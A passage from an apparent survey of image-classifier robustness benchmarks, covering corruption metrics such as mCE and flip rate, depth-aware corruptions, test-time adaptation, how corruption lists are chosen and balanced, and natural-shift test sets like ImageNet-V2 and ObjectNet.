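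Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mean corruption error (mCE) becomes the average error, and Croce and colleagues use the equivalent average accuracy on RobustBench. Any fixed baseline gives a common scale, but the choice of baseline can change which of two models ranks higher.

The choice between mCE and average accuracy seems to matter little in practice. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, by Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, lists both scores for nine networks, and the rankings agree except for one pair that ties on accuracy. A more likely mistake is to read an mCE as an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error on the corrupted images is 60.8% (39.2% accuracy).

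### Errors beyond the clean ones

Better clean accuracy lowers mCE even if corruption costs the network just as much accuracy, so relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 45.1, a relative corruption error of 104. On brightness, the rises are 8.3 and 13.0 points, which gives 64. (The calculation here starts from a rounded corruption error, so the result differs from the 62 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table.) Under noise, ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but its accuracy falls by more percentage points.

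*Relative mCE* is the average over the 15 corruptions. These are some of Hendrycks and Dietterich's results:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better clean accuracy explains most of the improvement. DenseNet-121, however, has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 even though it makes more errors on clean images.

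Relative mCE is only meaningful alongside clean error, because a classifier can score well on it without being accurate. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is wrong on 99.9% of ImageNet, clean or corrupted. Its error doesn't rise under corruption, so its relative mCE is 0, while its mCE is about 129.

### Changes of answer

Hendrycks and Dietterich's other benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer as an image changes slightly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames under one of ten perturbations, such as a slow rotation, a gradual change of brightness or a slide to the left by one pixel at a time. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the answer changes:

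$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\right]$$

Noise has no natural order in time, so each frame in a noise sequence is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the *flip rate*, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations.

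The object in the image changes size in tiny steps that are not chosen to cause errors. ResNet-18's prediction changes at 15.6% of these steps, or four to five times in 30. AlexNet's prediction changes at 23.53% of them, so ResNet-18's flip rate, expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's, is 66.

The formula doesn't use the correct label *y*, so a developer could measure flips on unlabelled video, whereas measuring accuracy would require labelling the frames. However, the formula doesn't penalize mistakes that stay the same from frame to frame, so the classifier that always gives the same answer once again gets a perfect score.

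Consistency and accuracy under corruption can also rank networks differently. ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), but VGG-19's predictions change less often, with a mean flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8. The flip rate may matter more for a system that tracks an object across video frames, provided its predictions are mostly correct.

### Corruptions that use depth

ImageNet-C's programs know nothing about how far away anything in the picture is. Their motion blur smears a nearby post and a distant hill equally, although a real moving camera would blur the post more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the geometry of the scene to avoid this. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

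$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ sets the fog's thickness. If $\beta$ is 0.05 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its own light and one 50 metres away keeps 8%.

The full set has 20 corruptions. Most need a depth value for each pixel, while changes of lighting or viewpoint need a three-dimensional model of the scene. Three kinds of sensor damage, including low-light noise, need neither. To make the severities comparable with ImageNet-C's, Kar and colleagues matched the two sets on structural similarity, which measures how closely an altered image resembles the original.

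ImageNet's photographs don't include depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with a neural network called MiDaS to build ImageNet-3DCC. They tested this approach on 1,280 images of scenes with known depth. A model's errors on images corrupted using estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using true depth.

The evidence for realism is more indirect. Kar and colleagues refocused 200 images with their own method and with Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. A model that predicts surface orientation made errors on the two sets of images that had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched After Effects less well. But After Effects is also a simulation, so the comparison doesn't establish that the corruptions match real out-of-focus photographs.

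Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to RobustBench in May 2022, saying that its corruptions are more realistic and that it can reveal whether existing models have overfitted to ImageNet-C. The leaderboard still ranks entries by ImageNet-C.

Kar and colleagues found broadly similar trends on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, with some differences. On ImageNet-C, a network trained on adversarially chosen noise beat one trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image. On ImageNet-3DCC, it only matched the AugMix network. Adding AugMix to another training method, DeepAugment, also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. Overfitting to ImageNet-C would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in which corruptions each benchmark contains, since that choice affects any average over corruptions.

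### Training on the test corruptions

Anyone can run ImageNet-C's programs on training images and train a network on the same 15 corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers who do it to say so. They cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds, so a high score obtained this way would overstate how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

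Hendrycks and Dietterich permit training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Permitted distortions can closely resemble the test corruptions, as uniform noise does Gaussian noise. But training on a similar distortion doesn't guarantee a better score. When they used uniform noise in stability training, every setting they tried made ResNet-50's mCE worse.

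*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) presents an adapter that corrects a network's internal signals on corrupted images, and it illustrates how complicated it can be to disclose which corruptions were used for training and testing. Its main tables combine results from 15 separately trained adapters, each tested on the one corruption left out of its training. Other methods use a single model for all corruptions, so a further experiment trains one adapter on all 15 test corruptions and tests it on the four tuning corruptions, which swaps the roles of the two sets.

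Both designs exclude the tested corruption from training but include similar ones. For example, an adapter tested on Gaussian noise has still been trained on shot noise and impulse noise. Excluding the whole noise group from training would be a harder test.

### Files, crops and severities

ImageNet-C's images are JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the released files are significantly harder for models than the same corruptions applied in memory without saving the result. Taori and colleagues therefore treat the two versions as separate tests.

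Resizing images can also change how models rank. ImageNet-C's images are already 224 by 224 pixels, but RobustBench used to enlarge them to 256 by 256 and then crop them to the central 224 by 224. When Croce and colleagues removed this step, the top two entries swapped places.

Some preprocessing is part of the method under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly retrained ResNet-50 on images with evened-out local contrast, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5. Removing noise from the images before classification raised mCE to 82.1. They suspect that the noise filter also erased fine detail from images without noise, which increased error on the other corruptions more than the filter reduced it on noise.

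Papers also differ in which part of the benchmark they run, so "error on ImageNet-C" can refer to different measurements. Many use only severity 5, where ResNet-50's error is 82.0%, compared with about 61% averaged over all five levels. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that most earlier work on adapting models during testing also uses RobustBench's selection of 5,000 images per corruption instead of all 50,000.

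### Adapting to the test images

Letting the model adapt to the corrupted images during testing, without their labels, makes a larger difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol assumes a fixed model that processes one image at a time. Schneider and colleagues argue that this assumption is too pessimistic for many uses, because a hospital scanner or a car in a sandstorm produces many images with the same corruption.

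Their method works on networks with *batch normalisation*, layers that rescale the network's internal signals using averages and variances recorded in training. Corruption shifts the signals, so the recorded values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues blend them with values measured on *n* test images. For the averages,

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

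and the variances follow the same rule. $N$ sets how far to trust the training values. With $N=16$ and eight test images, the test images get a third of the weight. The learned weights of the network stay as they were.

*Test-time adaptation* is the general name for such methods, and others go further. TENT also tunes a scale and an offset in each normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident. EATA does the same but skips images on which the network is very unsure. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, have the network learn from its own answers, with a loss function that tolerates some wrong ones. They chose their settings on the four tuning corruptions, as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended. The same ResNet-50 gets very different scores under these rules:

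| Adaptation of ResNet-50 | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| Normalisation, one image | 71.4 |
| Normalisation, 8 images | 65.0 |
| Normalisation, all images of a corruption and severity | 62.2 |
| TENT | 53.5 |
| EATA | 51.2 |
| Rusak and colleagues' self-learning | 50.5 |

Adapting only the normalisation layers gives ResNet-50 a score of 62.2, the same as the much larger ResNeXt-101 got without adaptation in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test. A ranking that mixed adapted and unadapted models would mostly reflect which models had been adapted. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting separate scores for no adaptation, adaptation with eight images and adaptation with the full set, which seems right.

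The gain depends on the model. For the largest network Schneider and colleagues tested, trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, normalisation raised mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Training sets of that size may already contain similar corruptions. But self-learning lowered the mCE of a smaller network with the same training from 51.7 to 40.9, and that of EfficientNet-L2, the best model on ImageNet-C at the time, from 28.3 to 22.0.

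More recent work mostly tests a model on one corruption after another and reports the plain error at severity 5. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, compare methods this way on ResNet-50. Error falls from 82.0% without adaptation to 65.2% with normalisation, 62.5% with TENT and 54.8% with RMT, the best method in their comparison. Vision transformers, a newer design, start from a lower error. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) lists a mean error of 42.4% on ImageNet-C with M2A, an improvement of 13.4 points. None of these figures is comparable with an mCE.

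In this protocol the model never resets between corruptions, so mistakes can build up. Maharana and colleagues report that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds through the corruptions without a reset. *Tempora* (2026), which tests nine methods under time limits, removes that risk by resetting the model before each corruption.

They also warn that the standard stream is unusually convenient, because the corruptions always come in the same order and the CIFAR-10-C tests use large batches of 200 images drawn at random. A car's camera might record 200 nearly identical frames of the same road. The published gains are better evidence for a system that stays in one condition and receives images of varied subjects than for one whose surroundings keep changing.

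Accuracy can also rise on average while falling under some conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tests normalisation, TENT and its own version of EATA on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, with one network and batches of 200. Accuracy rose by 12 to 13 points on average. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, TENT raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%.

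Each method still did worse than the unadapted network in six or seven conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.14 points for TENT at the lowest brightness severity. But the benchmark weights impulse noise at severity 5 the same as a slight change in brightness, which is far more common for most cameras. For those cameras, the expected benefit could be much smaller than 12 points, or even negative.

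## Choosing which corruptions to include

Most corruption benchmarks weight every corruption on their list equally, so the choice of list largely determines what the score measures. Adding a fourth kind of noise to ImageNet-C would raise the share of noise in the average from 20% to 25%, whether or not noise matters more than fog. Most designers picked their corruptions by judgement. A few stated their criteria, and some tested whether a different list would change the conclusions.

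### The criteria behind MNIST-C

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a corrupted version of MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer chose its 15 corruptions from a list of 31 candidates. Each corruption had to lower the accuracy of various models, leave a person still able to read the same digit, and be realistic enough that a model might plausibly encounter it in use. The set as a whole also had to cover many kinds of damage and avoid corruptions that look alike or cause similar drops in accuracy.

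Mu and Gilmer tuned each corruption to a strength that causes errors but leaves the digit legible. The accuracy of a standard convolutional network fell from 99.22% to 91.21%, so it made about 11 times as many errors. Most of the digits it got wrong are easy for a person to read.

The realism criterion looks the weakest in practice. One of the 15 corruptions is an edge-detection filter, and another inverts the pixel values along a vertical stripe through the digit. A scanner probably wouldn't produce either effect, though both add breadth. The non-triviality criterion may also make the test less demanding for networks of other designs, because Mu and Gilmer set the corruption strengths to expose weaknesses in convolutional networks.

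To see whether a network can learn to handle corruption in general, they trained the ordinary network further on all but one of the 31 candidates and tested it on the one left out. Averaged across the corruptions left out, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, which eliminated about 14% of the original errors. Training on all 31 raised accuracy to 98.0% and eliminated about 79% of the original errors.

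Surprisingly, three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on MNIST-C as the ordinary network did. Mu and Gilmer point to a peculiarity of MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to pure black or white. According to earlier work, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues thresholds pixel values at the midpoint, which removes small perturbations but doesn't help with a rotated digit or thick fog. Adversarial training had improved robustness on CIFAR-10-C, where this strategy isn't available. The MNIST-C result therefore supports testing defences on corruptions, but it is weak evidence that adversarial training generally makes networks worse at handling them.

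### Measuring how far two corruptions overlap

Mu and Gilmer avoided redundant corruptions by comparing drops in accuracy, but they had no fixed rule for when two corruptions were too similar. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) propose a score for this similarity. They consider two corruptions to overlap if training a network on one also makes it more robust to the other.

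The procedure needs three copies of the same untrained network. One copy, *standard*, learns from clean images only. A second, $m_1$, learns from a mixture of clean images and images with corruption $c_1$, and the third, $m_2$, does the same with $c_2$. All three then take a clean test and a test under each corruption. The robustness of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ is the fraction of its clean accuracy that it keeps:

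$$R_c^{m}=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The overlapping score compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the test corruption itself, and averages the two directions:

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

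Suppose the standard network keeps 60% of its accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 75%. Against blur, noise training gives half the benefit of blur training (15 points out of 30). Suppose also that under noise, the standard network keeps 50%, the noise-trained one 90%, and the blur-trained one 60%. Against noise, blur training gives a quarter of the benefit of noise training (10 points out of 40). The overlapping score is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375. A corruption paired with itself scores 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't help with the other.

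Averaging the two directions loses some information. If training on noise helps with blur, but training on blur makes the network worse on noise by the same proportion, the two terms cancel and the score is 0.

Laugros and colleagues computed the scores for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 of the ImageNet classes and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The two designs gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlap strongly. Less obviously, noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage an image's fine texture, also overlap significantly with one another.

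Overlap between corruptions can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (2025) covers systems that reconstruct a camera's path and surroundings from video, where each extra test takes considerable resources. It reports that performance under Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and spatter correlates highly with performance under the other image perturbations, and recommends using these four for a rough estimate. They are sensible for a quick check during development, but they won't reveal a weakness to something unlike any of the perturbations in the original list.

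### An unbalanced list

If many corruptions on a list overlap, a method that helps with one of them gets credit several times. Laugros and colleagues call such a benchmark unbalanced. To test ImageNet-C for this, they put the eight corruptions that overlap most (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) in one group and the other seven in a second. They then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions trained for robustness. One of these learned from images repainted in artistic styles (Stylized-ImageNet), one from noise that a second network had learned to make damaging (ANT), and the remaining two used AugMix and DeepAugment. They also added two corruptions that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C. *Border* paints over the edges of the image in a single shade, and *obstruction* covers a random square. These are the corruption errors, relative to AlexNet:

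| Training | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Every method improved much more on the first group than on the second. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in ImageNet-C, which the developers of three of the methods used to evaluate them. The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because ANT trains directly on noise and the ordinary network started with more errors to remove in the first group.

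The ranking depends on how the groups of corruptions are weighted. ImageNet-C gives the first group eight fifteenths of the total weight, and ANT then scores better than AugMix (63.7 against 65.5, where lower is better). If the first group counted for less than a third, AugMix would score better.

The last two columns, border and obstruction, are more worrying. Three of the four methods did worse than the ordinary network on both, and AugMix improved only on border. A dirty lens or a half-closed shutter is a realistic camera problem, and a developer who chose between these networks using only ImageNet-C would have no warning of these weaknesses.

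*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a driving benchmark, also shows how much the choice of corruptions can change a ranking. It ranks 11 driving models on clean camera images and again under each of nine corruptions, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. Under noise or overexposure, tau is 0.85, so the ranking hardly changes. Under snow, tau is 0.38, and 17 of the 55 pairs switch. OneVL rises from seventh to second under snow, while AutoVLA falls from sixth to last. A list of mostly noise corruptions would have nearly reproduced the clean ranking, while a list of mostly weather corruptions would have favored different models. Some of this difference may come from the strength of the corruptions, since more damaging ones can reorder models more.

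### Corruption categories and ImageNet-Syn2Nat

Laugros and colleagues first suggested adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. In a second paper from 2021, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, they looked for a way to build benchmarks whose scores correlate better with robustness to natural shifts. They used overlap to sort synthetic corruptions into categories.

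They name three properties that matter in building a benchmark: how many corruptions it contains, how many of the categories it covers and how evenly it covers them. If there are six categories, for example, a benchmark of 12 corruptions is balanced if it has two from each, but not if it has seven kinds of noise and one corruption from each of the other categories, even though it still covers all six.

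The earlier rule of excluding every corruption that overlaps with another would leave very few to choose from, and a benchmark with few corruptions depends heavily on the quirks of each one. Several overlapping corruptions per category do not unbalance the benchmark if every category has about the same number.

The three researchers used these principles to build ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a new benchmark meant to predict how robust image classifiers will be to natural shifts. Even a correlation of 0.75 between a benchmark's scores and robustness to natural shifts would explain only about 56% of the variation in that robustness between models.

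The categories are based on overlapping scores, which may depend on the networks used to compute them. It is reassuring that ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave very similar results in the earlier paper, but both are convolutional networks. A vision transformer might group the corruptions differently.

The measure of robustness is a bigger problem. Laugros and colleagues' overlapping score uses the ratio of a model's accuracy on corrupted data to its accuracy on clean data. By this ratio, a model that falls from 80% to 60% is less robust than one that falls from 50% to 40%, because it keeps 75% of its accuracy rather than 80%, even though it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted data. Correlations between such scores can partly reflect the models' clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues, who accounted for clean accuracy, often found little transfer from synthetic to natural shifts.

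### Realism, one corruption at a time

A correlation for a whole benchmark can also hide large differences between individual corruptions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared individual corruptions with their real counterparts. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The synthetic images were ordinary street photographs with ImageNet-C's corruptions applied at severity 3, and the real ones were photographs from similar places at night or in rain, snow or fog. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

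| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow was the best predictor of performance under real conditions, even though it doesn't look much like real snow to a person. Synthetic fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog, and frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, did better. A designer who judges realism by eye may therefore keep the wrong corruptions. The low figure for brightness is less informative because that corruption makes an image lighter, while night makes it darker.

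Agnihotri and colleagues' evidence supports using a broad average over synthetic corruptions to compare models of this kind. They also conclude from this average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. That conclusion is too strong, because all their real images show driving scenes and the synthetic fog would mislead someone who cares about fog in particular.

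Benchmarks can also pursue realism by starting from the equipment. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, chose 23 corruptions for systems that count people in crowds by following an image from the scene through the lens and the sensor to the compressed video file. This captured corruptions that a list based on ImageNet-C would miss, such as lens flare, clipped highlights and lost data packets. They added two families, for distracting objects and for people hidden from view. For rain and snow, they matched contrast, brightness and colour saturation to the ranges in real bad-weather photographs.

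Hasan and Peng's list also includes corruptions that can change the correct answer. Cropping a picture of a crowd, for example, removes people and lowers the correct count. Seven of the 23 corruptions can change the count, and for those Hasan and Peng update it and divide the average error by the share of people still visible. If a crop removes 20% of the people and the average error is 40, the adjusted error is 50. Without the updated count, the benchmark would penalise a model for correctly leaving out people who are no longer in the picture. Updating the labels lets a designer include blocked views and shifted cameras, which Mu and Gilmer's criterion of unchanged meaning would often rule out.

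The nine most damaging corruptions all arise while the camera forms or transmits the image. Blurring distant parts of the scene was the worst, nearly doubling the counting error on average, while cast shadows raised it by only 11.5%. These separate results are more useful than the overall average to anyone installing such a system, because they suggest where a better lens or a higher bit rate would help.

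### Corruptions that resemble the training images

Even a well-balanced list of corruptions can make a model look more robust than it is if the model was trained on images that resemble them. The usual rule, repeated in the survey *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), is to keep the test corruptions out of training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this isn't enough.

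They study *data augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images so that a network learns from more varied examples. In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks with different augmentations and tested them on motion blur. Shifting or rotating the images helped a lot, but changing their colours didn't help. None of the training images had motion blur, but the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look blurred when overlaid.

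To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use a network trained on normally augmented images. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. They describe an alteration $t$, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by the average change it makes to those numbers:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if their descriptions are close together. To compare an augmentation method with a corruption, they take a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of the alterations that the method produces and find the one closest to the corruption's average:

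$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\Big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[f(c)\big]\Big\|$$

Mintun and colleagues call this the *minimal sample distance*. They use a minimum instead of an average because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. A method that only occasionally produces something like a test corruption can therefore still do well on it.

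They then formed 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of nine basic alterations, trained a network with each, and compared its errors on CIFAR-10-C with the distances between its scheme and the corruptions. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so the closer a scheme came to a corruption, the fewer errors the network tended to make on it. Brightness was an exception. Some resemblances are hard to anticipate. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, comes close to ImageNet-C's frosted-glass blur, probably because that blur shuffles pixels in a way that looks like noise.

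### A deliberately dissimilar test set

If resemblance explains part of the success of these methods, they should do worse on corruptions that don't resemble ImageNet-C's. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in the same feature space to create ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They also made a similar set for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-C-bar corruptions include checkerboards, sparkles and the rippling light patterns that form under water. The researchers matched the difficulty of the two sets for a network with ordinary augmentation and fixed the selection method before seeing how other augmentations performed, so they didn't choose corruptions to make a particular method fail.

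The table below gives ResNet-50's error rates on both sets. The last two columns show the ordinary network's error minus each of these rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
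| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied. On the new set, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. The methods that combine many different alterations generally held up better, which fits the explanation, since a varied method is more likely to produce something close to an unfamiliar corruption. (The last three rows use networks that other researchers had trained with different settings, so their gains are less exact.)

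Five other networks, which owe their robustness mainly to their design or to more training data, did not show this pattern. Their errors rose by at most 1.1 points, and three did better on the new set. This makes it unlikely that ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder.

The new set also has weaknesses. It has only ten corruptions, so removing two can change the verdict on a method. One of the ten, blue sample noise, is similar in concept to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure did not capture the similarity. All the augmentation methods reduced error on it. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboards, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, against 57.4% for the ordinary network, so their remaining gains would almost disappear. AugMix would still be ahead at 54.3%.

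Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions that were unlike those in an existing benchmark, whether or not a camera would ever produce them, whereas Kar and colleagues chose theirs to be as close to real conditions as possible. A checkerboard corruption is a fair test of whether robustness extends to something new, but a good score on it is of little direct interest to a carmaker. For practical uses like this, Mintun and colleagues suggest looking for corruptions that are as close as possible to real ones in feature space. They also think that differences in this closeness may explain why Taori and colleagues and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on synthetic images carry over to real ones.

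### Holding corruptions back

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are then tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation methods use only about ten basic alterations. With so little data, standard practice would be to tune a method on one set of corruptions and test it on another set not used to develop it.

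ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions make a weak held-out test because they closely resemble the main 15. For instance, speckle noise is similar to the other noises, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur. *BIRD* (2025) nevertheless uses them this way. It trains "teacher" networks on the 15 main corruptions, passes their robustness on to "student" networks and tests the students on the other four. Good results on this test are mainly evidence of transfer between similar corruptions, even though it includes one held-out corruption from each of the four groups.

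In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) make the more demanding choice to report results on both the original and the dissimilar set. One of the methods they compare adds noise in patches, and they exclude every noise type that appears in the test sets. This follows the usual rule, though a noise type they allow may still resemble frosted-glass blur.

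Most of these benchmarks also apply one corruption at a time, although a photograph taken from a moving car on a rainy night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Continuously Changing Corruptions, which Wang and colleagues include in their survey, applies corruptions in pairs and varies their strengths. Fifteen corruptions give 105 pairs, so even a short list provides many combinations that a developer is unlikely to have trained on. However, these combinations still contain only the kinds of damage the designer thought to include.

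## Natural shifts and the metrics used on them

New photographs can differ from a clean test set in ways that no designer thought to program, and in many ways at once. A program can add fog without changing the rest of the scene, but a picture from another town shows different objects in different light and is taken with a different camera. To interpret a low score on such pictures, readers need to know how their collectors found, selected and labelled them.

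### Repeating the original collection

The mildest natural shift comes from repeating a dataset's original collection procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images, this way in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and accepted only uploads from about the same period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then followed the original instructions to select the images that showed the right class.

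Every model did worse on the new test set, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning on the same validation images had inflated the old scores, since the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

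ImageNet-V2 was designed to match the original ImageNet validation set on *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure this frequency exactly, so two sets with matching measurements may still differ in their true selection frequencies.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten workers judge each image, and every image is either clear (80% of people would select it) or doubtful (50% would). In an already filtered collection like ImageNet, perhaps four fifths of the images are clear, and those with seven votes have an average true selection frequency of 0.76. In raw search results, where perhaps four fifths are doubtful, images with seven votes average only 0.59. Matching on votes would therefore put many doubtful images in the new set.

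*The Many Faces of Robustness* estimates the corrected drop at 3.6%. If that is right, most of the original drop came from less typical photographs, and models perform better on a faithful copy of ImageNet than the first result suggested. Comparisons between models on ImageNet-V2 are less affected, because all the models are tested on the same images.

### Random poses in real homes

In most photo collections, an object's class correlates with its background and pose. Chairs, for example, appear upright, on floors and from the front. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to break these correlations by controlling background, viewpoint and rotation. Through a phone app, they asked workers to photograph a household object in one of four kinds of room, from one of three angles and in one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. An animated box on the screen showed the pose. For nearly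 all classes, the app showed no example picture, because one might have led workers to choose similar-looking objects.

The app specified in advance which object workers should photograph, but in 23% of submissions they had photographed a screen instead. Barbu and colleagues had every image checked by hand and kept 50,000 of 95,824. They told the checkers to reject only clear violations, so that images wouldn't be dropped merely for being hard to recognise.

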